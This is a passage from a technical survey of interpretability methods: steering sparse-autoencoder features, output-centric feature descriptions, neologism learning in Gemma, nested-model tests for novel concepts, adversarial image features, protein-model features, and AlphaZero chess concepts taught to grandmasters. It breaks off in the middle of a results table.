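Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both sides. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it were fed straight to the model's output step. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest triggers that appear in this list. For the output score, they strengthen the feature on a neutral prompt, find the highest-ranked token from the list, and use its rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens:

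$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The output score is $P$ after strengthening the feature minus $P$ before.

One feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it moderately does little, but at high strength the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Strengthening it makes the model write about hair, a topic that the text activating the feature doesn't suggest.

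In random samples from every layer of two Gemma models, few features scored highly on both measures. Features in early layers mostly reflected the input, and those in the last third mostly promoted particular words. Arad and colleagues found that keeping only features with an output score above 0.9 roughly doubled how often steering produced the intended words. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that activation statistics alone don't identify the best features for steering. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), strengthening supposedly helpful features from a standard TopK dictionary gave a win rate of only 26%.

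Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures. The model may still use them to affect later features instead of the next word, which neither score would detect. A concept that people lack could well be an intermediate step of this kind, so a low output score is weak evidence that a feature isn't such a concept.

### Descriptions based on effects

If a feature's triggers make no sense, its effects might. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of describing features by their effects. The simpler one projects the feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary:

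$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_i)$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the table that turns activations into a score for every token. The list $w$ therefore shows which tokens the direction would promote or suppress if nothing else affected the scores. The other method clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random text snippets and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, an explainer then describes what the tokens have in common.

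Explaining a feature can require looking at both the texts that activate it and the words it promotes. For example, one feature is active on texts about business and competition and promotes words related to war. Neither fact explains the feature alone, but together they suggest "trade war" and "bidding war". An explainer given only the business texts would probably produce a vague description, and a person might not do much better.

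To test a description, Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated text while strengthening the feature it described, then did the same for two random features. A judge tried to pick the text that matched the description. For one group of Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, the judge succeeded 49% of the time with ordinary descriptions and 55–57% with descriptions based on the feature's effects, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Ordinary descriptions were generally better at predicting what activates a feature. Combining the two kinds of description improved both results.

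They also compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, using only features whose descriptions had passed both tests. In 41 pairs, the descriptions were similar. In 23, each covered a different part of a larger idea, and in another 23, the effects suggested a broader concept than the triggers did. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. An explainer that uses only triggers will therefore often miss part of what a feature does, even when its description passes.

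The same methods can help with features that seem never to be active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 of these "dead" features, based on the words the features promote. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the main stream of activations that runs between layers, but only 9% of those from inside the feedforward parts of the model. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and a single token. Such a prompt shows that the feature can be active, but a single token is hardly normal text, so it doesn't show that the model ever uses the feature.

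Ronge and colleagues found a case where steering corrected a bad description. A feature in layer 29 of Llama had the description "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature evidently responds to the letters "coff". This is an explainer failure that a person could spot as soon as someone tried the right word.

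Descriptions based on a feature's effects can miss novel concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can only describe effects that show up as tokens in the vocabulary, and may struggle even with a simple concept like a token's position. Pierucci and colleagues mention the Jacobian Lens, a newer tool for finding internal patterns that make words more likely later in the text. It might catch slower effects, but it also relies on words. If a feature is still unreadable after these methods have been tried, explainer failure is less likely than before, but only for concepts that change which words the model chooses.

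### What a specific effect rules out

A specific, repeatable effect on behavior is good evidence that a feature is not just noise. It is weaker evidence that the feature is one of the model's own units, because steering along one direction also moves the activations along every similar direction.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied features related to refusing harmful requests and looked for the lowest strength at which each one raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 features reached this threshold. Features with many close neighbors in the dictionary usually needed less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in one layer of the 9B model. Khan and colleagues explain that steering a feature also pushes along its neighbors' directions, which adds to the effect. If two directions have a cosine similarity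 of $c$, pushing by $\alpha$ along one also pushes by about $\alpha c$ along the other.

An artifact can therefore change behavior because it overlaps with a direction the model uses. In the earlier example of absorption, the "state" feature had a cosine of 0.71 with the model's direction for words beginning with "sta", so a push of 10 along the feature moves the activations by 7.1 along the "sta" direction. The effect would be specific and repeatable, even though the model has no unit that combines "state" and "sta". Such overlap may also explain why dictionaries with partly random directions did so well on the editing test. Khan and colleagues didn't steer with random directions, so we can't tell how many of those would have raised the refusal rate by 10 points. They also discarded about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 as broken.

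To check whether a candidate feature's effect really comes from its closest neighbors, a researcher could steer along those neighbors, separately and in mixtures, and see whether they reproduce the effect. A candidate whose effect they can't reproduce is more likely to be a unit of the model. If a mixture of two familiar features reproduces the effect equally well, there is no need to suppose that the model has an unfamiliar concept.

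Even then, the candidate could be an explainer failure. The "coff" feature and Gemma's feature for words related to reputation both had specific effects, and both turned out to encode something ordinary. A better steering experiment would reveal this only if researchers could infer a description from the effects.

### New words for machine concepts

All these methods describe features in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues argue for new ones. They treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines, and point out that people often coin words for complicated things they need to discuss. They think useful words have the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, while "thing" is too general to convey much.

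Hewitt and colleagues defend using a word for a concept instead of a long description. They argue that if we described a house every time we wanted to mention one, conversation would be painfully slow, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument that words are convenient, but it doesn't show that the concept is unfamiliar, since everyone knew what a house was before they had to describe one. They also accept that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean that we understand it.

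Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on the model Gemma 3 4B. They add a new word to the model's vocabulary and put it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". Each prompt comes with a chosen answer $y^{(c)}$ that shows the concept and a rejected answer $y^{(r)}$ that is typical of the model. Training then adjusts only the new word's embedding $E_{\text{new}}$, the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the model:

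$$\min_{E_{\text{new}}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,L\big(x, y^{(c)}, y^{(r)}\big)\right]$$

The loss $L$ falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to both the rejected answer and its own likelihood before training. Everything else in the model stays the same, so the new word can only trigger abilities the model already has.

The researchers then ask the model what the word means. They request synonyms, or put a series of questions to the model and have a stronger one condense its replies into a longer definition. Finally, they test the definition by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word. The table shows how far each version moved the model from its normal behavior (0%) to that of the training examples (100%):

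| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The model had never been given a definition of any of these words, so it is surprising that most long definitions worked. But some of this success may come from the stronger model detecting a pattern in the replies. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", which the replies may have used more often.

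### The word "lack"

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, and its list included "absence", "no" and "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions for the untrained model. It answered a request for a tiramisu recipe with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Oddly, the added sentence shortened the model's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

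The word "lack" also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had played no part in the training. The median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people would consider unrelated but that produces the same behavior in machines. It shares no word pieces with any synonym for brevity they could think of, such as "laconic", so spelling doesn't explain the effect. The transfer shows that the association isn't a quirk of one set of weights. But both models come from Google and may have learned it from similar data, so a test on models from other companies would be more informative.

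On the scale used in the table, "lack" moved Gemma 65% of the way to single-sentence answers:

$$\frac{42.9 - 15.8}{42.9 - 1.2} \approx 0.65$$

Putting an unusual word in the request doesn't automatically shorten the answer. In the main experiment, asking for a "statement" answer moved the model 86% of the way and "text" moved it 60%, but "record" had no effect. These three words give only a rough idea of what to expect from an odd request, and a proper baseline would need many random words.

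"Lack" is probably not a novel concept. The researchers trained the new word on short answers, and brevity is an ordinary idea. Only the link between that idea and the word is unfamiliar, and someone asked for a "lack answer" might still guess that it should leave something out. To look for a subtler distinction, researchers could compare "lack" answers with ordinary short answers of the same length. If "lack" consistently removed explanations but kept the facts, for example, the model would be treating it differently from "short", although "without explanations" is also a familiar idea.

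Some of the other odd synonyms may simply be left over from the existing word whose embedding Hewitt and colleagues used as the starting point for training the new word. The new word for short answers started at "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The new words for "like", flattery, refusal and wrong answers all started at "single". The synonyms for "like" included "solitary" and "lone", and those for flattery included "unique" and "unrivaled". These synonyms may still have some effect, since "unrivaled" moved the model 25% of the way to flattery, but we shouldn't read them as the model's own name for the concept. Repeating the training from several starting words would show which synonyms persist.

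To apply the method to an unreadable feature, a researcher could strengthen the feature, train a new word on the resulting texts, and ask the model to define the word. If the definition makes sense to people and predicts when the feature activates on new texts, that would suggest an explainer failure. But the "lack" case shows that a definition can work in a prompt even when people learn nothing from it, so a phrase that reproduces a feature's effects does not necessarily explain the feature.

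Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word, "likely", for a concept that is harder to put into words, namely answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. They trained it together with words for short answers and answers with more numbers. It succeeded 67% of the time, while giving the model a few examples succeeded 28% of the time. The concept is closer to a machine's own, since a model's probabilities define it and no person chose what the answers should have in common.

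However, brevity seems to explain much of the result. Asking for a "short" answer produced a likely one 72% of the time, more often than asking for a "likely" answer did. The word "likely" may still have some effect apart from length. When the researchers asked for answers with numbers, 10% were likely, and adding "likely" to the request raised this to 24% without making short answers more common. But the share of answers with more numbers also fell, from 97% to 77%, which could account for some or all of the increase.

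## Whether a feature predicts what named concepts do not

Changing a feature can show that a model uses it, but not whether people already have the concept. To find out, researchers can check whether the feature still helps predict something after accounting for every familiar concept on their list.

### The nested-model test

Let $y$ be an outcome that researchers can observe, such as whether a language model refuses a request. Let $c$ be the values of all the named concepts for that request, and $h$ the activation of the unreadable feature. The researchers fit two statistical models on training data, one that predicts $y$ from $c$ alone and one that also uses $h$. Statisticians call such models nested, because the larger one contains everything in the smaller one. The researchers then compare the two on $n$ new cases:

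$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{p(y_i \mid c_i, h_i)}{p(y_i \mid c_i)}$$

$\Delta$ is the average gain in bits. It is positive if the feature raises the predicted probability of the outcomes that occurred. It must be measured on new cases because adding any variable, even a random one, usually improves the fit to the training data.

In an invented example, researchers have 1,000 new requests, and their only named concept is whether a request mentions a weapon. Two unreadable features, A and B, are each active on 200 of the requests. The table shows how many requests the model refuses:

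| Requests | A active | A off | B active | B off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a weapon | 96 of 160 (60%) | 144 of 240 (60%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Don't mention a weapon | 4 of 40 (10%) | 56 of 560 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| All | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 800 (25%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 800 (22.5%) |

Both features predict refusal when considered alone. The model refuses twice as often when A is active as when it is off, but only because A tends to be active on requests about weapons. Within each of the first two rows, the refusal rate is the same whether A is active or off, so A's $\Delta$ is 0. B still makes a large difference within each row. If the training data had the same refusal rates, B's $\Delta$ is about 0.071 bits per request, or 71 bits in total.

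A useless feature could also gain a few bits by luck. If the smaller model's probabilities are correct, the chance that a useless feature gains $b$ bits or more in total is at most $2^{-b}$. A single feature chosen in advance therefore needs $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits to keep the false-alarm risk below 5%. But if researchers search a dictionary of 16,384 features and accept a 5% risk for each, as many as 819 useless features could pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of features, which raises the requirement by $\log_2 16{,}384 = 14$ bits, to 18.3. B easily passes with 1,000 requests. With 200, its expected gain would be about 14 bits, and it would probably fail.

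In practice, the smaller model's probabilities are never exactly right. Researchers can therefore shuffle the feature activations among requests that have the same named concepts, repeat the whole search many times, and check whether the best feature in the real data scores higher than nearly all the best features from the shuffled data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) similarly argues that researchers who generate hypotheses on a large scale should test them on the same scale.

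### Controlling for known differences

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, apply a similar idea to dictionary features. In their example, language about national parks in American political speeches helps predict the speaker's party because public lands are unevenly distributed across the states, not because parks are inherently partisan.

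One of their methods divides texts into groups, such as speeches about the same policy area, and subtracts each group's average from both the feature and the outcome. In the invented example, this would leave no relationship between feature A and refusals. It also gives more weight to rare groups. To test the method, Xu and colleagues planted known differences between two collections of congressional bill summaries. When the relevant topics were scarcest, the method recovered the differences with an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for a search that ignored the groups.

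Subtracting averages doesn't work if a feature has opposite effects in different groups. For example, a feature might make refusals more common for medical questions and less common for fiction. To find such features, Xu and colleagues add the product of each feature and each group variable to the statistical model. This was the only method that recovered planted differences that reversed direction between groups, but it is unreliable for rare groups, because the product is then almost always zero.

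Xu and colleagues control for a few variables that a researcher chooses, which suits their aim of finding useful hypotheses. A feature that is still predictive after those controls is new only relative to those variables, so a search for novel concepts would need to control for many more.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders have disappointed mainly in tasks that start with a known concept. In 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers based on dictionary features did no better than classifiers that used the activations of Gemma 2 9B directly. That isn't surprising, because a reconstruction of the activations can't contain more information than the activations themselves. Peng and colleagues think dictionaries are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover an unknown concept.

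Much of the evidence comes from a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025. It trains a dictionary on numerical representations of whole texts, selects the features that best predict an outcome, and has a language model describe them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that surprise predicted more engagement with news and that mentions of food safety issues predicted lower restaurant ratings. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as prompting a language model or counting phrases, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Another study used features of chatbot responses to show that people's recorded preferences often favored toxic responses and disfavored those that emphasized environmental sustainability.

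Once a feature has a description, such as "surprise", researchers can label headlines for surprise and check whether it predicts engagement without using the feature itself. Peng and colleagues rightly see this as a strength, because it exposes bad descriptions. However, they define concepts by their descriptions in natural language. If a feature predicts engagement well but its description doesn't, the hypothesis fails and the feature drops out of the analysis, so the method will tend to discard novel concepts.

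A researcher looking for novel concepts could keep the discarded features, add each one's description to the list of named concepts, and repeat the nested test. If a feature still improves the prediction, its description has left something out.

Peng and colleagues also discuss the gap between models that use all the information and models that use only features people specified. Measuring this gap would be a sensible first step, because if a flexible model with access to all the activations predicts refusals no better than the named concepts do, searching thousands of individual features is unlikely to be worthwhile.

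### Image patterns that people can't see

The best-known patterns that predict an outcome but mean nothing to people come from image classifiers. Someone can change a picture of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a network now labels it a gibbon. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these changes exploit real patterns in the data. They use "feature" for any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a useful but non-robust feature satisfies:

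$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

Here $\delta$ ranges over the permitted small changes, and "inf" selects the most harmful one for each image. The feature normally indicates the right class, but one of these changes can make it indicate the wrong one.

To test whether such features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

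1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a class at random, such as "cat". Change the pixels slightly until the classifier answers "cat".
3. Label the changed image "cat", although people still see a dog. Do the same for the other images.
4. Train a new classifier on these images and labels, then test it on normal images with correct labels.

In a harder version, they gave every image of a class the same wrong label, so that all dogs might become cats. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection:

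| Training data | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because everything people could see in the training images pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier that had learned from the dogs visible in those images would label normal dogs as cats.

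This design has an advantage over the nested test for finding unfamiliar concepts, because researchers don't have to list the concepts people can see. They choose labels at random, which makes the labels unrelated to nearly everything visible. This is hard to do with text, since people can see any change to a word.

Different networks also seem to use similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on relabelled images made with a single ResNet-50. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for ResNet-50.

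### Real patterns or artifacts

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, Buckner (2020) points out that a predictive pattern may be an artifact, which arises systematically from the interaction between an instrument and the world, rather than a property of the thing it predicts. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to fall as the train passes. The change carries information about the train's motion, but someone who didn't know about the Doppler effect might think the horn itself had changed.

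Buckner's other example comes from signal processing. If we approximate a sudden jump by adding smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but is misleading about the signal's height there.

Non-robust image features could be like this, or they could be like the colors in a bird's plumage that birds with four types of color receptor can see and most people can't. Both kinds of pattern would be reproducible, predictive and invisible to us, so we couldn't tell them apart by accuracy alone. Buckner recommends looking for the same feature with several very different methods, and working out which kinds of network and training produce it.

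Other evidence weakens the claim that these patterns mean nothing to people. Buckner cites experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed which label a computer would give adversarial images. They guessed correctly at rates well above chance.

Buckner also describes Eric Wallace's objection that the new classifier in the relabelling experiment may simply have picked up what the old one had learned, since its labels came from a classifier trained on correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that the old classifier could have passed on what it had learned only through non-robust features. Their reply answers the objection as far as whether such features carry information, but it doesn't show whether the features are artifacts of how both networks learn.

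Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this by varying the training method. They made images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, then trained networks on them using ordinary training with labels and three methods without labels, which included filling in hidden parts of an image and removing noise from it. They divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on normal images. On the Tiny ImageNet collection, non-robust features scored 0.65 with labels, but 0.07 and 0.14 with two of the other methods. Robust features scored 0.88, 0.78 and 0.86, in the same order.

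Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. But they extracted the features from classifiers trained with labels, which may have favored that kind of training. A pattern can also be real even if it is useful for only one task. In a language model, a pattern could be an artifact of training and still be a distinction that the model represents and uses. We would then learn something about the model from it, but not about the world.

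Patterns that predict labels in one dataset may not work on other data. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. On one set of tissue images, a classifier that had learned only non-robust features reached 59% balanced accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. When they added blurring, noise and similar distortions to the test images, such classifiers fell to slightly above chance on all but one set. We would expect this drop if the features were quirks of a dataset, but blurring also destroys real patterns in fine detail. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that it would be useful to test on images from independent sources.

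*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that the patterns may be mixtures of features. Suppose a network's "cat" direction has a cosine of 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. Activating one of these features at strength 0.1 adds only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ to the "cat" reading, but activating all 100 adds 1, which might be as much as a real cat would add. The change to the image would look like noise because it combines 100 unrelated features, each of which could be familiar.

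In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made networks easier to fool with adversarial attacks, and that training networks to resist these attacks reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only how this training affected superposition, which they measured indirectly using a dictionary's reconstruction error. They also propose that their theory explains the relabelling result. They didn't test it on relabelled images, but it remains a plausible alternative to the view that networks detect something in cats that we don't.

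### Unlabelled features in protein models

Biology offers a better chance of checking a prediction independently. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and protein language models learn by filling in missing ones. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained dictionaries on one such model, ESM-2, and compared the features with annotations in the protein database Swiss-Prot.

One feature responds to a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a known sequence motif. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in another database, InterPro, and found a reference to the motif. They confirmed a missing annotation for peptidase S1, a type of protein-cutting domain, in the same way. A third feature suggested where certain molecules bind to bacterial enzymes, but Simon and Zou say this needs further validation.

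*Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) compares features from the protein language model ESM-2 with more than 20 sources of annotation and finds at least 491 missing entries for CATH, a classification of protein structures. As an independent check, it aligns the three-dimensional structures of the regions where a feature is active. Of 10,240 features, 615 were active on consistently similar structures in unannotated proteins from environmental samples. This is impressive because ESM-2 learns only from sequences. The check is computational, so laboratory experiments would still be needed to establish what the proteins do.

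In these cases the database lacked a label for the protein, but biologists already knew of the Nudix box and peptidase S1, so the features detected new instances of known concepts. Even a feature that matches nothing in Swiss-Prot may correspond to a known concept. Simon and Zou describe one that detects a hexapeptide beta helix, a structural motif that biologists can name but Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate.

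Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, come closer to identifying a novel concept. They found predictive protein features with no known functional association and suggest that these may play a role in unknown mechanisms, a hypothesis that biologists still need to test.

Many features have no label. *RumiFold* (2026) compares the features of a protein-folding model with 9,276 annotated concepts and labels a feature only if it predicts a concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size. 13.7% of features got a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. The true share is probably higher, because the test counts every missing annotation as evidence against a match.

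The remaining 86% aren't necessarily candidates for novel concepts, since the lists are far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, because identifying a motif by experiment takes a lot of work. In such a field, a feature could easily predict more than the named concepts do and still represent something a specialist would recognize.

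### Other reasons for an improvement

A feature that passes the nested test could owe its success to something other than a novel concept. Each possibility calls for a different control:

| Possible reason | Control |
|---|---|
| A quirk of the dataset | Test on data from another source, without refitting either statistical model |
| A mixture of named concepts | Let the smaller model use combinations and curved relationships |
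| A familiar concept missing from the list | Show experts the cases where the feature helps most, then add their suggestions |
| A named concept with inaccurate labels | Use several labellers and check their errors |

A feature can predict well on held-out data by picking up a quirk of the whole dataset. If most of the dangerous requests came from one website, a feature that recognizes the site's formatting would predict refusals equally well in the training and test portions. Testing the feature on requests from other websites would reveal the problem.

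Combinations of named concepts are harder to rule out. Suppose a model refuses mainly when a request mentions both a weapon and a school. If a statistical model predicts refusals by only adding the separate effects of the two concepts, a feature for the combination will improve its predictions. Including every pair of concepts in the statistical model solves this, but 50 concepts have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so researchers need a lot of data or a method that limits how many combinations it uses. If the only successful formula combined dozens of concepts in a way nobody could follow, the feature might still deserve to count as novel, even though familiar concepts determine its value.

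Missing concepts are the most serious problem, because no list is complete. *PLM-eXplain* divides a protein model's representation into a part built from known properties and a compressed remainder. Researchers could measure how much the remainder improves a prediction, then extend the list of known properties and measure again. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) extends the list in one direction by describing features in terms of protein geometry. If the improvement stays the same after several independent groups of experts add to the list, the feature is a good candidate for teaching. The AlphaZero researchers similarly used a novelty score to select chess concepts.

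Inaccurate labels can make a concept that is already on the list look new. In the weapon example, suppose the labeller misses 80 of the 400 requests that mention a weapon. The "no weapon" group now has 680 requests, and the model refuses about 16% of them. A feature that detects weapons perfectly would split this group into 80 requests with a 60% refusal rate and 600 with a 10% rate. The feature would pass the nested test even though "mentions a weapon" was on the list.

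## Whether people can be taught the concept

A feature that passes the prediction test is worth trying to teach to people. The most ambitious attempt so far used chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero.

### Searching for the concept behind a plan

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, they check whether one agent can teach it to another, who then does better at the task. For example, someone who has learned the concept of a beak can point out the beaks of birds they have never seen. A distinction that AlphaZero used but no other agent could learn wouldn't count as a concept.

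AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search leaves a record of the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and of the lines it rejects. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept is a direction in the network's activations, and that the preferred line contains more of the concept than the rejected one. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a rejected line. They look for the vector $v$ that solves:

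$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

The quantity $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and minimizing it leaves most entries at zero. The inequality needs a small margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it.

Suppose the activations had only three numbers. On the preferred line they are (2, 5, 1) after one move and (3, 4, 2) after two. On the rejected line they are (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 4). The middle number is higher on the preferred line both times, so $v$ can be zero everywhere except in the middle.

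Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. They also compare the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off later, which leaves fewer possible vectors and makes it less likely that $v$ mixes several concepts.

To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart in Elo rating, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker.

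### Filtering for teachability and novelty

This search produces many vectors that represent well-known concepts or fit only a single position. The teachability filter removes vectors that don't help another player. For each vector, Schut and colleagues found more positions, called prototypes, in which it satisfies the same inequalities. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in less than 20% of a concept's prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

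This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the concepts with published learning curves, the student improved much more with prototypes than with random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

But the student trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions. So the prototypes seem to be good chess lessons in general, and some of the student's improvement was probably unrelated to the concept.

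The novelty filter compares how well two sets of directions can rebuild the concept vector. Schut and colleagues ran human grandmaster games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network, and calculated the main directions of the activations for each. With $k$ directions from human games, $u_i^{H}$, and $k$ from AlphaZero's games, $u_i^{A}$, the novelty score is:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{H}\Big\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{A}\Big\rVert_2^2$$

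Each term is the error left after the best possible reconstruction. In an invented example, $v$ is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the human directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and AlphaZero's are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The human directions can't reconstruct the 0.8, which leaves an error of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. AlphaZero's directions reconstruct the whole vector and leave no error, so the score is $0.64 - 0 = 0.64$. A concept along (1, 0, 0) would score 0 because both sets contain that direction.

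Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter and left about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The novelty score is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because it compares how AlphaZero represents the positions people reach with how it represents the positions it reaches itself. The score doesn't measure how grandmasters think about those positions. A grandmaster might understand a plan but rarely get the chance to play it. The vectors also come from AlphaZero's games, which may make them easier to rebuild from those games whether or not people know the concept.

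Random vectors would be a useful baseline. At any given $k$, both sets of directions should rebuild a random vector about equally well, so its score would be positive roughly half the time. A positive score at every $k$ is less likely to occur by chance, but we can't tell how much less likely without that baseline.

Schut and colleagues have evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. In layer 19 of the network, activations from AlphaZero's games span 8,269 independent directions, while those from human games span 7,857. The raw board positions span almost the same number of directions in both sets, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people, which Schut and colleagues offer as a reply to the objection that AlphaZero's games are longer and simply include more kinds of position. This is a good reply, but it is still an assumption that what is absent from human games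 is unknown to humans.

### A queen sacrifice that depends on a pawn

In one prototype, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster who tried the puzzle chose e3, following the usual advice to develop pieces and control the center. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5, where Black can attack it by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, which leads to the same position as the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

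Four moves after the bishop goes to g5, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, this trades 9 points for 6, and White then keeps developing pieces instead of attacking immediately. The sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable. According to Schut and colleagues, White has the better position with the pawn on h6 but would be losing without it.

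In another prototype of the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move. Five moves later, White sacrifices a pawn near its own king, which gains space but goes against the usual advice about material and king safety.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They say this description may not fully capture the concept, and that it isn't immediately clear exactly what the two examples have in common. They also measured how the concept relates to labelled ones and found links to "space" and "recapture". These links help locate the concept among familiar ideas, but we can't tell from them what it adds.

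### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then worked with four current or former world champions. They chose players of this level because knowledge beyond the human frontier should be easiest to learn for people who are already there. Each player got a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. The study had three phases:

1. The player tries to find the best continuation in a set of puzzles.
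2. The player studies the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The player tries to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or last test. The players saw no descriptions of the concepts and no labels grouping the puzzles, so they had to find any common pattern themselves. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

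| Player | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
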